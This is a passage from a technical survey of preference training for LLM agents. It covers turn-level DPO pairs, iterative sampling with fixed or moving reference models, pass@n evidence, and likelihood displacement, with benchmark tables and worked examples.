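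Five continuations make the label depend less on luck, but the threshold matters at least as much. Suppose both turns are equally good and lead to success 60% of the time. With all-or-nothing rewards, the expert's turn would score more than 0.5 higher in about 5% of comparisons, and higher by any amount in about 37%. Xiong, Song and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5 on ALFWorld but only 0.01 on WebShop. WebShop gives partial credit, so the 37% doesn't apply exactly, but a threshold this low filters out very little noise.

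For up to 82% of WebShop pairs, the label agreed with hand-written rules that score each page the agent visits. But this check used a threshold of 0.35, so the pairs used in training were probably less accurate.

The table below shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. InterCodeSQL is a set of database queries. The ALFWorld column covers the test set of new task instances, which is meant to measure generalisation beyond the training data.

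| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without turn-by-turn comparisons | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without whole-attempt pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |

Removing the turn-by-turn comparisons lowers performance more than removing the whole-attempt pairs on all three benchmarks. The figures for ETO and IPR are the best over several rounds, so they overstate both methods' performance. On WebShop, IPR took about three times as long to train as ETO. A separate network that predicts the scores can replace the continuations, but it raised the WebShop reward to only 68.9.

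### Rejecting turns that nobody executes

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) omits the continuations. At each turn of an expert's attempt, the current model writes four possible next turns. The program discards those it cannot parse and those that call the same tool with the same arguments as the expert. It then pairs the expert's turn with the remaining turn to which the model gives the highest probability. The program never runs this rejected turn, so it does not need to restore the environment.

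Unlike imitation, this method trains the model on its own likely mistakes. If the model tends to cancel the first order at once, that turn becomes the rejected one. But the label rests entirely on the assumption that the expert's turn is better. When the expert opens the first order and the model would open the second, the two turns are equally good, yet the method rejects the model's choice. It could also reject asking the customer for the order number. With no outcome to reveal the error, training penalises a sound alternative because the expert did not use it.

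Chen and Yuille also acknowledge that the method trains the agent only in states from the expert's attempts. An expert never cancels the wrong order, for example, so the agent never practices dealing with that mistake. Xue and colleagues designed their reflection pairs for this situation.

### One decision in several formats

A tool call is text, and two calls can differ in wording as well as in what they do. If the tool for cancelling is named `cancel_order`, the model can lower the loss by making this string less probable everywhere, without learning when cancelling is appropriate. Chen and Yuille describe the log-probability of decision $u$ written in format $\phi$ as the sum of a part $G$ that depends on the decision and a part $H$ that depends on the wording. The difference between the expert's decision $u^+$ and the rejected one $u^-$ is then

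$$\underbrace{G(u^+ \mid s) - G(u^- \mid s)}_{\text{decision}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\phi \mid s, u^+) - H(\phi \mid s, u^-)}_{\text{wording}} .$$

The same decision is worded differently in each format. If the effects of wording roughly cancel out across formats, the average over many updates mostly reflects the decision.

They therefore write each pair in one of four formats, chosen at random for each update. One of their examples looks up a customer named Yusuf Rossi by name and postcode:

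| Format | Tool name | How the call is written |
|---|---|---|
| Base | `find_user_id_by_name_zip` | After the word "Action" |
| JSON | `find_user_id_by_name_zip` | Between tags that mark a tool call |
| Renamed | `lookup_customer_by_name_zip` | After the word "Action" |
| Combined | `lookup_customer_by_name_zip` | Between tags that mark a tool call |

The name and postcode are identical in all four. The program also rewrites the list of tools in the prompt, so the new name always refers to a tool the agent can see. Both members of a pair use the same format, so the model cannot tell them apart by format alone.

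Another variation changes the history by inserting a wrong tool call and an invented error message before the expert's turn. The program also adds a sentence to that turn about trying a different approach. The right decision stays the same only if the inserted call had no effect, which is a reasonable assumption for a failed lookup. If the inserted call is a cancellation, the history would also have to make clear that the order is still open.

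The format variations helped most when test prompts differed from those in training. On StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 90.9% with the full method and 88.0% without them. When Chen and Yuille changed the tool names, descriptions or layout of the test prompts, the scores fell to 85.5% and 76.6%. The method was also robust to seven kinds of change that were absent from training.

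Varying the formats also improves plain imitation, so the benefit of the pairs has to be measured against SFT with the same variations. On the retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, the success rates in percent over three seeds were:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | SFT | SFT, varied formats | ETO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 35.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 26.5 | 32.6 | 38.5 |
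| 9 | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 41.4 |

Agentic-DPO gains 12 to 18 points over imitation with varied formats. It also beats ETO's whole-attempt pairs at every model size, although ETO's results for the largest model varied widely between seeds. The pairs may not account for all of the gain, because training also includes an imitation term throughout, and that term initially affects the model much more strongly than the pairs do. Chen and Yuille report no run with that extra imitation alone. They trained on released retail trajectories and tested on the released retail tasks, without discussing whether the two overlap. If there is overlap, part of the gain could come from familiarity with the tasks.

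### Searching over turns

Tree search can label an agent's turns as well as reasoning steps. *Agent Q* (Putta and colleagues, 2024) applied it to web tasks. According to Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, the model in *Agent Q* evaluates intermediate steps itself, whereas their own method uses a fixed number of branches and verified final outcomes.

Averaging over repeated visits makes the value of a turn less dependent on one lucky continuation. In the lamp example, a search could follow "open the first order" to several endings before comparing it with "cancel the first order". But the number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of turns. Three alternatives at each of ten turns lead to 59,049 different endings, compared with the 21 attempts per task in *Davinci-Tool*, so a search has to abandon some branches early.

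Self-evaluation helps with that decision, but the label then depends partly on the model's own judgement. Whatever led the model to cancel the first order by mistake may also lead it to judge the cancellation efficient. Final outcomes can correct that judgement only on branches that the search follows to the end.

Search also depends more on restoring the environment, because it repeatedly returns to earlier states. On a shopping site, it can safely go back after opening a product page, but not after placing or cancelling an order. To explore such actions, the search needs a simulated copy of the site, and the quality of the resulting pairs is limited by how closely the copy matches the real site.

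## Repeating the cycle of sampling and training

Preference pairs go out of date as the model learns from them. Suppose a model doubles 48 instead of halving it in 30% of its attempts at the clips problem, and leaves out the April sales in another 10%. Doubling then accounts for three-quarters of its failures. If one round of training cuts the doubling error to 1% of attempts but the omission only to 8%, the omission accounts for eight out of nine remaining failures. Most of the old pairs still concern doubling, so the model needs to make new attempts before it can learn much more.

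### The loop

Xiong and colleagues repeat the following cycle three times:

1. Start from the model after SFT, $\pi_0$, and use a frozen copy of it as the reference model.
2. Take a new set of problems and let the current model attempt each one $n$ times. A second model may contribute some of the attempts.
3. Check the final answers, filter out suspicious successes, and pair a success with a failure on each problem.
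4. Train on the pairs with the M-DPO or M-KTO loss. The result is the new current model.
5. Either keep $\pi_0$ as the reference model or replace it with the new model.
6. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the version that does best on held-out problems.

Many later recipes use the simplest setup. In *DIVE* (2025), for example, the previous round's model generates all the attempts and also serves as the reference model.

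### Why fresh attempts help

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive how a single DPO update changes the probability of a response. The probability rises if the response wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts, and falls if it wins fewer. The change is proportional to this gap and to how often the response appears in the pairs. A response that never appears gets no direct update, although its probability can change when similar responses are updated. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend updating the source of the samples and the reference model between rounds.

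Training on new attempts by the updated model helps more than adding pairs from the old one. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on written solutions to GSM8K problems. One round of training brought its accuracy to 73.1%. Doubling the number of pairs in that round gave 74.8%, while a second round with new attempts at the same problems gave 78.0%.

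The model doesn't have to generate new attempts after every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model generating the attempts. They tested the results on Math500, a set of 500 MATH problems.

| Attempts come from | Math500 (%) |
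|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 |
| The starting model throughout | 53.7 |
| A model refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 |
| A model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 |
| The current model at every update | 58.7 |

The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the three refreshed versions are about equally good and all beat the version with old attempts. Runs with fresh attempts could also update the reference model, which may explain part of their advantage. For chat, refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable, perhaps because the 1,000 prompts lasted only about 32 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that less frequent refreshing suits agents, because their long rollouts can then run in parallel with training.

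### Scores from round to round

The table shows two sets of results by round. Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-7B with Python, while Pang and colleagues trained their Llama 2 model without tools. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH | Llama 2, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 77.5 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
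| Round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | | | 81.6 | | |

The first round brings the largest gain in every column. Several later gains, such as those in Gemma's second round and Llama 2's fourth, are no larger than the standard error of a single score. Llama 2 gained far more on GSM8K than Gemma did, but it started as a general chat model, while Gemma had already learned from 510,000 worked solutions. Pang and colleagues also added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred solution.

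Gemma was given about 20,000 new problems in each round, so its later gains combine the effects of new attempts and new problems. Llama 2 was given the same roughly 7,500 GSM8K problems in all four rounds, which Pang and colleagues think limited what it could learn.

Results from agents support that explanation. ETO reused its tasks and expert attempts, and its scores declined after one or two rounds. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LoopTool*, changed the tasks from round to round while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to call tools. They used GRPO rather than preference pairs. GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with others at the same task. After each round, a larger model judged the agent's errors, corrected faulty labels, and wrote four variations on each example that the agent had got wrong or that had been mislabeled. Overall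 accuracy on version 3 of BFCL rose from 65.2% to 71.2%, 73.0%, 74.3% and 74.9%.

For comparison, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained for the same number of updates on the original examples alone. Accuracy levelled off by the second round and declined after the third. GRPO samples new attempts throughout training, so training on old attempts can't explain the decline. The agent seems to have learned what it could from those tasks, and their uncorrected labels may have lowered accuracy further. Removing the new variations from the full method lowered the second-round score from 73.0% to 71.5%, and removing the label corrections lowered it to 71.3%.

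*MedAgentGym* (2025) reports the same slowdown with preference pairs. Its agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes code to analyse biomedical data, was first trained on 1,000 of its own successful attempts, then with two rounds of DPO using eight new attempts per task. Each stage improved the agent, but by less than the one before.

### A fixed or a moving reference model

Replacing the reference model after each round made a large difference to Gemma's accuracy. Gemma finished at 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH with a moving reference, compared with 79.9% and 48.0% when $\pi_0$ stayed the reference throughout. The first round, which uses $\pi_0$ as the reference in both versions, ended at 81.5% and 49.1%. With a fixed reference, the later rounds therefore brought no gain and may have done some harm.

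The choice determines which objective the loop optimises. With a fixed reference, every round looks for the policy that maximises utility minus the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. With a moving reference, the penalty limits only the distance covered in one round. If each round reached its optimum and the tool's replies were fixed, trajectory probabilities after $T$ rounds would be

$$\pi_T(\tau \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{T u(\tau)/\beta}.$$

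The policy after $T$ rounds is the optimum of a single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$. As $T$ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and the loop comes closer to maximising utility alone. The idea comes from mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits the size of each step but not the total distance moved.

For the model that solves the clips problem in 40% of attempts, one optimal round with $\beta = 2$ raises the success rate to 52%. The second and third rounds raise it to 64% and 75% if the reference moves, but further rounds leave it at 52% if the reference is fixed.

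This idealised account explains the direction of Gemma's result but not its size. With the $\beta = 0.1$ that Xiong and colleagues used, one optimal round would multiply the odds of a correct attempt by about 22,000. In practice, the share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round of sampling to 76% in the last, which multiplies the odds by 3.6. Training stopped long before the optimum, so the fixed penalty alone did not keep the model from improving further. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a moving reference works better here because an answer checker is more accurate than the reward models used for chat, and because correct solutions are a small part of the possible outputs, which makes variety less important.

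Weakening the pull towards $\pi_0$ may worsen performance on other tasks, since a strong pull helps the model retain what it already knew. The tests don't measure this effect, because both cover the same kinds of problem as the training data.

Online DPO on mathematics also seems to benefit from a moving reference. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed, the model's answers sometimes became extremely short and its validation reward fell. A high learning rate made this more likely.

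A related choice is whether each cycle trains the previous cycle's model further or restarts from the initial model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) used repeated DPO to strengthen personality traits, such as a belief in being lucky, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The preferred replies came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model. The trait grew stronger over the cycles when training continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when it restarted from the initial one. The model that each cycle started from was also its DPO reference, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the reference. The result suggests that new data alone may not make changes accumulate.

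Using the newest model as the reference can make the next round worse, because the model's errors carry over. In chat experiments in *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano reached 28.7% in the second round, then fell to 23.4% in the third. The third-round win rate was 31.6% when the reference was an average of the parameters of earlier rounds' models, and 38.8% when the weight of each model in that average was learned. Gemma showed no comparable drop over three rounds, but its labels came from an answer checker and it had new problems each round.

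### How far to move in each round

The coefficient $\beta$ affects later rounds as well as the current one, because the model trained in one round generates the attempts for the next.

| $\beta$ | GSM8K after three rounds | MATH after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

On GSM8K, the smallest $\beta$ gave the largest gain in the first round, which matches earlier results from chat models trained for only one round. But Xiong and colleagues report that models trained with such a weak penalty quickly began to produce less varied attempts. These attempts made less useful training pairs, and the second and third rounds added little. With $\beta = 0.5$, the model stayed closer to its reference model and improved less in each round than with $\beta = 0.1$.

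A researcher who chose $\beta$ after one round would therefore have picked the value that ended up performing worst on GSM8K. The evidence that 0.1 is the best value is weaker, because each setting has only one run and the order of 0.01 and 0.5 is reversed on MATH.

### Attempts from an earlier model

In the main experiments, a third of the attempts came from the previous round's model. The first round had no previous model, so Xiong and colleagues used two versions of the SFT model, one trained for three passes over the data and the other for one. When the current model wrote all 30 attempts, the final scores were 83.1% instead of 83.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% instead of 51.2% on MATH. The difference on MATH appeared in the third round, which brought no gain without the older model's attempts.

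Older attempts can help despite the case for fresh ones, because an older model can supply failures that the current one has almost stopped producing. If the current model solves a problem 99% of the time and its predecessor solves it 90% of the time, thirty attempts by the current model have a 26% chance of including at least one failure. With twenty attempts by the current model and ten by its predecessor, the chance rises to 71%. However, most of these failures come from the older model, so the extra pairs often concern mistakes that the current model rarely makes. Including a minority of older attempts is a reasonable compromise, though the experiment tested only this one mixture.

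More attempts per problem also produce more pairs, but the benefit soon levels off.

| Attempts per problem | Problems covered in round 1 (%) | Final GSM8K | Final MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 83 | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 92.5 | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Going from 12 to 30 attempts per problem raises the total in each round from about 240,000 to 600,000. The model then solves about five more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, but no larger a share of the MATH problems. The model very rarely solves the extra problems that 30 attempts cover, and a single pair may not teach it much about them. For an agent whose attempts take minutes instead of seconds, 12 would be a more sensible starting point.

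### The narrowing of samples

As the share of correct attempts rises from 47% to 76%, the average number of failures in 30 attempts falls from about 16 to 7. More and more problems have no failures and drop out of training. The remaining attempts also become more alike, so a second failure on the same problem often adds little to the first.

On the science questions, the number of pairs Pang and colleagues collected fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer got many of the questions wrong. It fell in the third round even though they had raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to get more varied attempts.

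Lanchantin and colleagues measured the narrowing as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. In mathematics training, entropy fell sharply with both DPO and GRPO whenever the attempts came from an updated model. It seemed stable when all attempts came from the starting model, but the measurement would then miss any narrowing of the trained model. Adding a reward for high entropy to the loss did not reliably solve the problem. Entropy fell less in chat training, where a reward model gives graded scores and improvement is more gradual.

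Another approach is to plan the variety in advance. *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) trains a model to write supplements to an agent's queries. Its first DPO round includes new types of supplement and combinations of types, while later rounds focus on the types that work. Harder tasks can also make failures common again. *UI-Genie* (2025), which improves a phone-operating agent by repeated fine-tuning instead of preference pairs, makes the tasks more complex in each of its three rounds.

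### What the regret theorem guarantees

Earlier attempts, higher temperatures and similar devices are practical ways to make a model explore. Xiong and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the loop with a more systematic form of exploration. It concerns *regret*, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big),$$

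where $J$ is the expected utility minus the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. For a broad class of problems, the theorem guarantees with high probability that regret grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per round then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on it. The result holds even if the environment's replies are random and the learner doesn't know their probabilities at the start.

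The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and utilities have a known upper limit.
- The learner starts with a set of possible utility functions and a set of possible environments, and the true ones are among them.
- Past attempts reveal enough about new ones that the learner can't go on being surprised indefinitely. (The theorem measures this with a quantity called the Eluder coefficient.)
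- For any candidate utility and environment, the learner can compute the optimal policy exactly.
- A second policy explores by seeking out the trajectories about which the remaining candidates disagree most.

None of this is feasible for a language model. The practical loop replaces the exact computation with a few hundred updates on the M-DPO loss, and the exploring policy with attempts from the previous round's model. The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which an answer checker's labels don't, and that the reference model is fixed, whereas the best results came from a moving one. Xiong and colleagues note that earlier theory covers the objective without a penalty and could extend to preferences, but they don't prove the extension. The bound shows that the problem is learnable in principle if the learner keeps exploring, but its constants are unspecified,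 so it can't be used to predict how much three rounds should achieve.

### Drawing out existing ability or adding new ability

The scores above come from one attempt per test problem. Xiong and colleagues also measured pass@$n$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $n$ attempts. Training improved pass@$n$ when $n$ was small, but beyond about 16 attempts the models did about equally well before and after training on both GSM8K and MATH. The researchers conclude that preference learning made the model more likely to use what it had already learned, rather than giving it new knowledge.

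Such a result can still come with a large practical benefit. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 50%, pass@16 rises only from 81% to nearly 100%, but a user who asks once is five times as likely to get the right answer.

The way the loop builds pairs also makes this outcome likely. A problem enters training only if at least one attempt succeeds, and in the first round the model failed all 30 attempts on 7.5% of the problems. It can solve such problems later only if what it learns from other problems carries over to them. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues partly avoided this limit by adding the human-written solution to the successful attempts.

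The quality of the starting model also matters. After one pass of SFT, Gemma scored 41.1% on MATH, and preference training raised this to 46.7%. After three passes of SFT, it scored 46.1%, and preference training raised this to 51.2%. The gains were similar, so most of the initial difference remained.

Preference training does more than make the model give its most common answer more often. On GSM8K, the Llama 2 model of Pang and colleagues scored 81.6% with a single answer after training, compared with 70.7% by majority vote over 32 answers per problem before training. The trained model's single answers also beat the original model's majority vote on MATH (20.8% to 18.8%) and on the science questions (86.7% to 82.9%). The original model may still have produced the right answer in at least one of its 32 attempts.

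Most recent evidence on this question comes from online reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. As training went on, the success rate for one attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell, so some correct solutions had become too rare to find in that many attempts.

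Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right number through a wrong argument. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model could solve, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

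*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, in another run that appeared to have levelled off, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to drawing out existing ability, but allows that long training can modestly improve reasoning.

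Other results are harder to explain without new ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the problems in the Manufactoria-HAS task family, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. If the first measurement covered the 100 test problems, it included 12,800 failed attempts, so the original success rate was probably below 0.03%. Training on pairs of complete successes and failures could not have started this process, because the model had not yet produced a complete success.

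Results also depend on the task and model size. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over its original version on AIME problems as the number of attempts grew, while a 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage throughout. On logic puzzles, which were probably rarer in the models' earlier training data, models of both sizes learned to solve problems that the original models had not solved. The paper also warns that pass@$n$ depends on sampling settings such as temperature.

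Reinforcement learning can therefore add ability under some conditions, but these experiments don't show that iterative preference learning does. When pairs are based on final answers, the direct evidence from GSM8K and MATH suggests that training mainly draws out ability the model already has. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, is one way to add new ability. Yue and colleagues found that it enlarged the set of problems a model could solve.

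## Why training can make good turns less likely

Preference training can make good turns less likely because the DPO loss can fall while both outputs in a pair become less likely.

Take the shop's agent in the lamp example, just after it has looked up the customer's account. A pair prefers opening an order to cancelling the first order unseen. The agent's probabilities before and after training might be:

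| Next turn | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an order (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| Cancel the first order (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.79 | +1.37 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (−0.92 + 3.40) ≈ 0.25, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58. Yet the agent now opens an order less than half as often as before. Most of its turns match neither turn in the pair, such as cancelling the second order without looking at it or writing a tool call that the program can't parse.

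In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*. The preference loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred outputs. It is benign if the lost probability moves to outputs that are about as good, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

### What one update does

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise the preferred and the rejected output fastest. With $m$ for the margin, a DPO update on one pair moves the parameters along

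$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big).$$

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out what a small step of this kind does to each output. In terms of log-probabilities, the changes are proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \ \text{ (preferred)}, \qquad g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2 \ \text{ (rejected)}.$$

Lowering the probability of the rejected output also lowers that of the preferred one, to the extent that their log-probability gradients, $g_l$ and $g_w$, point the same way. The preferred output becomes less probable overall when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which can happen only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for the preferred output and by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8 for the rejected one. Both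 outputs become less probable, while the gap between their log-probabilities widens by 2.6.

A small step never shrinks this gap. Jian and colleagues state a similar guarantee for the gap between the probabilities themselves, but the same example contradicts it when the preferred output has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 1%, because the preferred output then loses more probability in absolute terms.

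Training tends to create the imbalance in gradient lengths. Xiong and colleagues write each gradient as $\nabla \pi / \pi$ and argue that the rejected term dominates once $\pi(y_l)$ is far below $\pi(y_w)$, so the model mostly unlearns rejected outputs. The imbalance arises because the probability of a nearly certain token can barely increase. The small denominator alone does not explain it, because $\nabla \pi$ shrinks along with $\pi$. When each output is a single token, and the preferred token has a probability of 95% and the rejected one 1%, the gradient with respect to the tokens' scores is more than 20 times as long for the rejected token.

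The factor $\sigma(-m)$ should eventually stop the unlearning, but it shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected output can become 22,000 times less probable relative to the preferred one before the factor drops from 0.5 to 0.27.

Displacement occurs because all outputs share the same parameters. If every possible turn had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the preferred turn's score, lower the rejected turn's score and leave the others unchanged. The preferred turn would then always gain probability, however long the gradients were.

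Jian and colleagues tracked one training run of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The preferred output's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected output's fell throughout. The expression for the preferred output turned from positive to negative, as the analysis predicts. They also argue that probability tends to shift toward whatever output was already most likely. In a test on the question "11 × 12 = ?", they trained on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most probable answer. The five correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted one.

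### Similar outputs

Displacement can occur even when outputs are short and no examples conflict. Razin and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, using one-token answers to whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

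Their explanation starts from the last layer of a language model, which holds a vector for every token and compares it with a vector for the current context. The larger the inner product, the more probable the token. A DPO update moves the context vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's, so any token whose vector points along the difference gains. In this invented example, the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for plainness:

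| Token | Vector | Inner product with "No" − "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Never | (3, −1) | −5 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 4 |

"Never" is the more strongly negative word, so subtracting it gives (−1, 2), a direction that leads away from negation. "Yes" gains the most, although it appears in no pair. A token becomes more probable only if its score rises by more than the average, weighted by probability. If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, the average change is 0.15, so "No" becomes less probable. (The example keeps the token vectors fixed, whereas real training moves them too.)

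For longer outputs the context vector changes with every token. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected output. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, which they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2 .$$

They predict more displacement for pairs with higher scores. To test this, they ranked the pairs in a chat dataset by score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, and preferred responses in the lowest-scoring group became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

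The score depends on length as well as meaning. In current models, the inner products between context vectors are nearly always positive, so a longer rejected output adds positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often the longer of the two. This may help explain why SDPO training collapsed when the rejected segment was longer.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the share of these training prompts that the models refused, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. They also note that DPO often improves general chat performance,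 which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

### Pairs of turns that share a history

Turn-level pairs look vulnerable to this problem because the two turns follow the same history and may differ in only a few tokens. For example, an agent's calls to cancel two different orders might be identical except for the order number. The text before the number then contributes nothing to the update, and most of the text after it contributes almost nothing. The training signal therefore comes mostly from a few tokens that the model represents similarly.

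The CHES score equals $S_w \cdot (S_l - S_w)$, which is zero for identical outputs, so two nearly identical turns of equal length should score close to zero. Clearly different turns of equal length score lower, usually below zero. A pair scores higher when the agent reasons at length before the wrong call and briefly before the right one. A shared history of several thousand tokens may also make the context vectors more alike than in two whole attempts that have diverged, though this is only a guess.

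None of these studies compared displacement in turn-level and trajectory-level pairs, so the size of the risk is unknown. Some recipes still take precautions. When Tang aligned attempts message by message, the program discarded pairs whose two turns were more than 80% similar as text. Given the edit distance result, this filter may miss the pairs that cause the most displacement. Computing CHES scores takes only one pass of the model over the data, so researchers could check an agent's pairs before training on them.

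The source of the turns also matters. When a pair contrasts an expert's turn with the agent's own, the expert's turn is usually less probable under the agent's policy and has a larger gradient. This should favour the expert's turn early in training, but the advantage shrinks as the agent learns that turn and unlearns its own.

### Learning rates and warning signs in agents

In preliminary runs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Xiong and colleagues saw the model's reasoning collapse after only a few training steps. Training improved the model when they used rates of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ or $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and fresh attempts by the current model. They suggest that fresh attempts give both outputs in a pair a fairly high probability at the start, so that both gradients remain useful, and that small steps keep the model in that region. This explanation fits the gradient analysis, but they report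 no scores for the collapsed runs and did not test the lower rates and the fresh attempts separately. They also suspect that KTO suffers less because its good and bad examples don't come in pairs, so the rejected ones don't dominate every batch. That would fit the results on preference trees, where KTO helped two models that DPO made worse.

The clearest measurements from a tool-using agent come from Tang, who trained the customer-service agent in 16 configurations and gives details for three. The table shows the average implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected turns, where the rejected reward is the preferred reward minus the margin.

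| Steps | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | Best of the 16 |
| 150 | 0.20 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | Banking reward fell to 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.15 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | Severe forgetting in airline and retail |

The margin between the rewards of preferred and rejected turns grew as the agent got worse. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly did not reflect the decline either, at 93%, 91% and 94%. Only the reward of the preferred turns tracked the agent's performance. Even in the best run, nearly all of the margin came from making rejected turns less probable.

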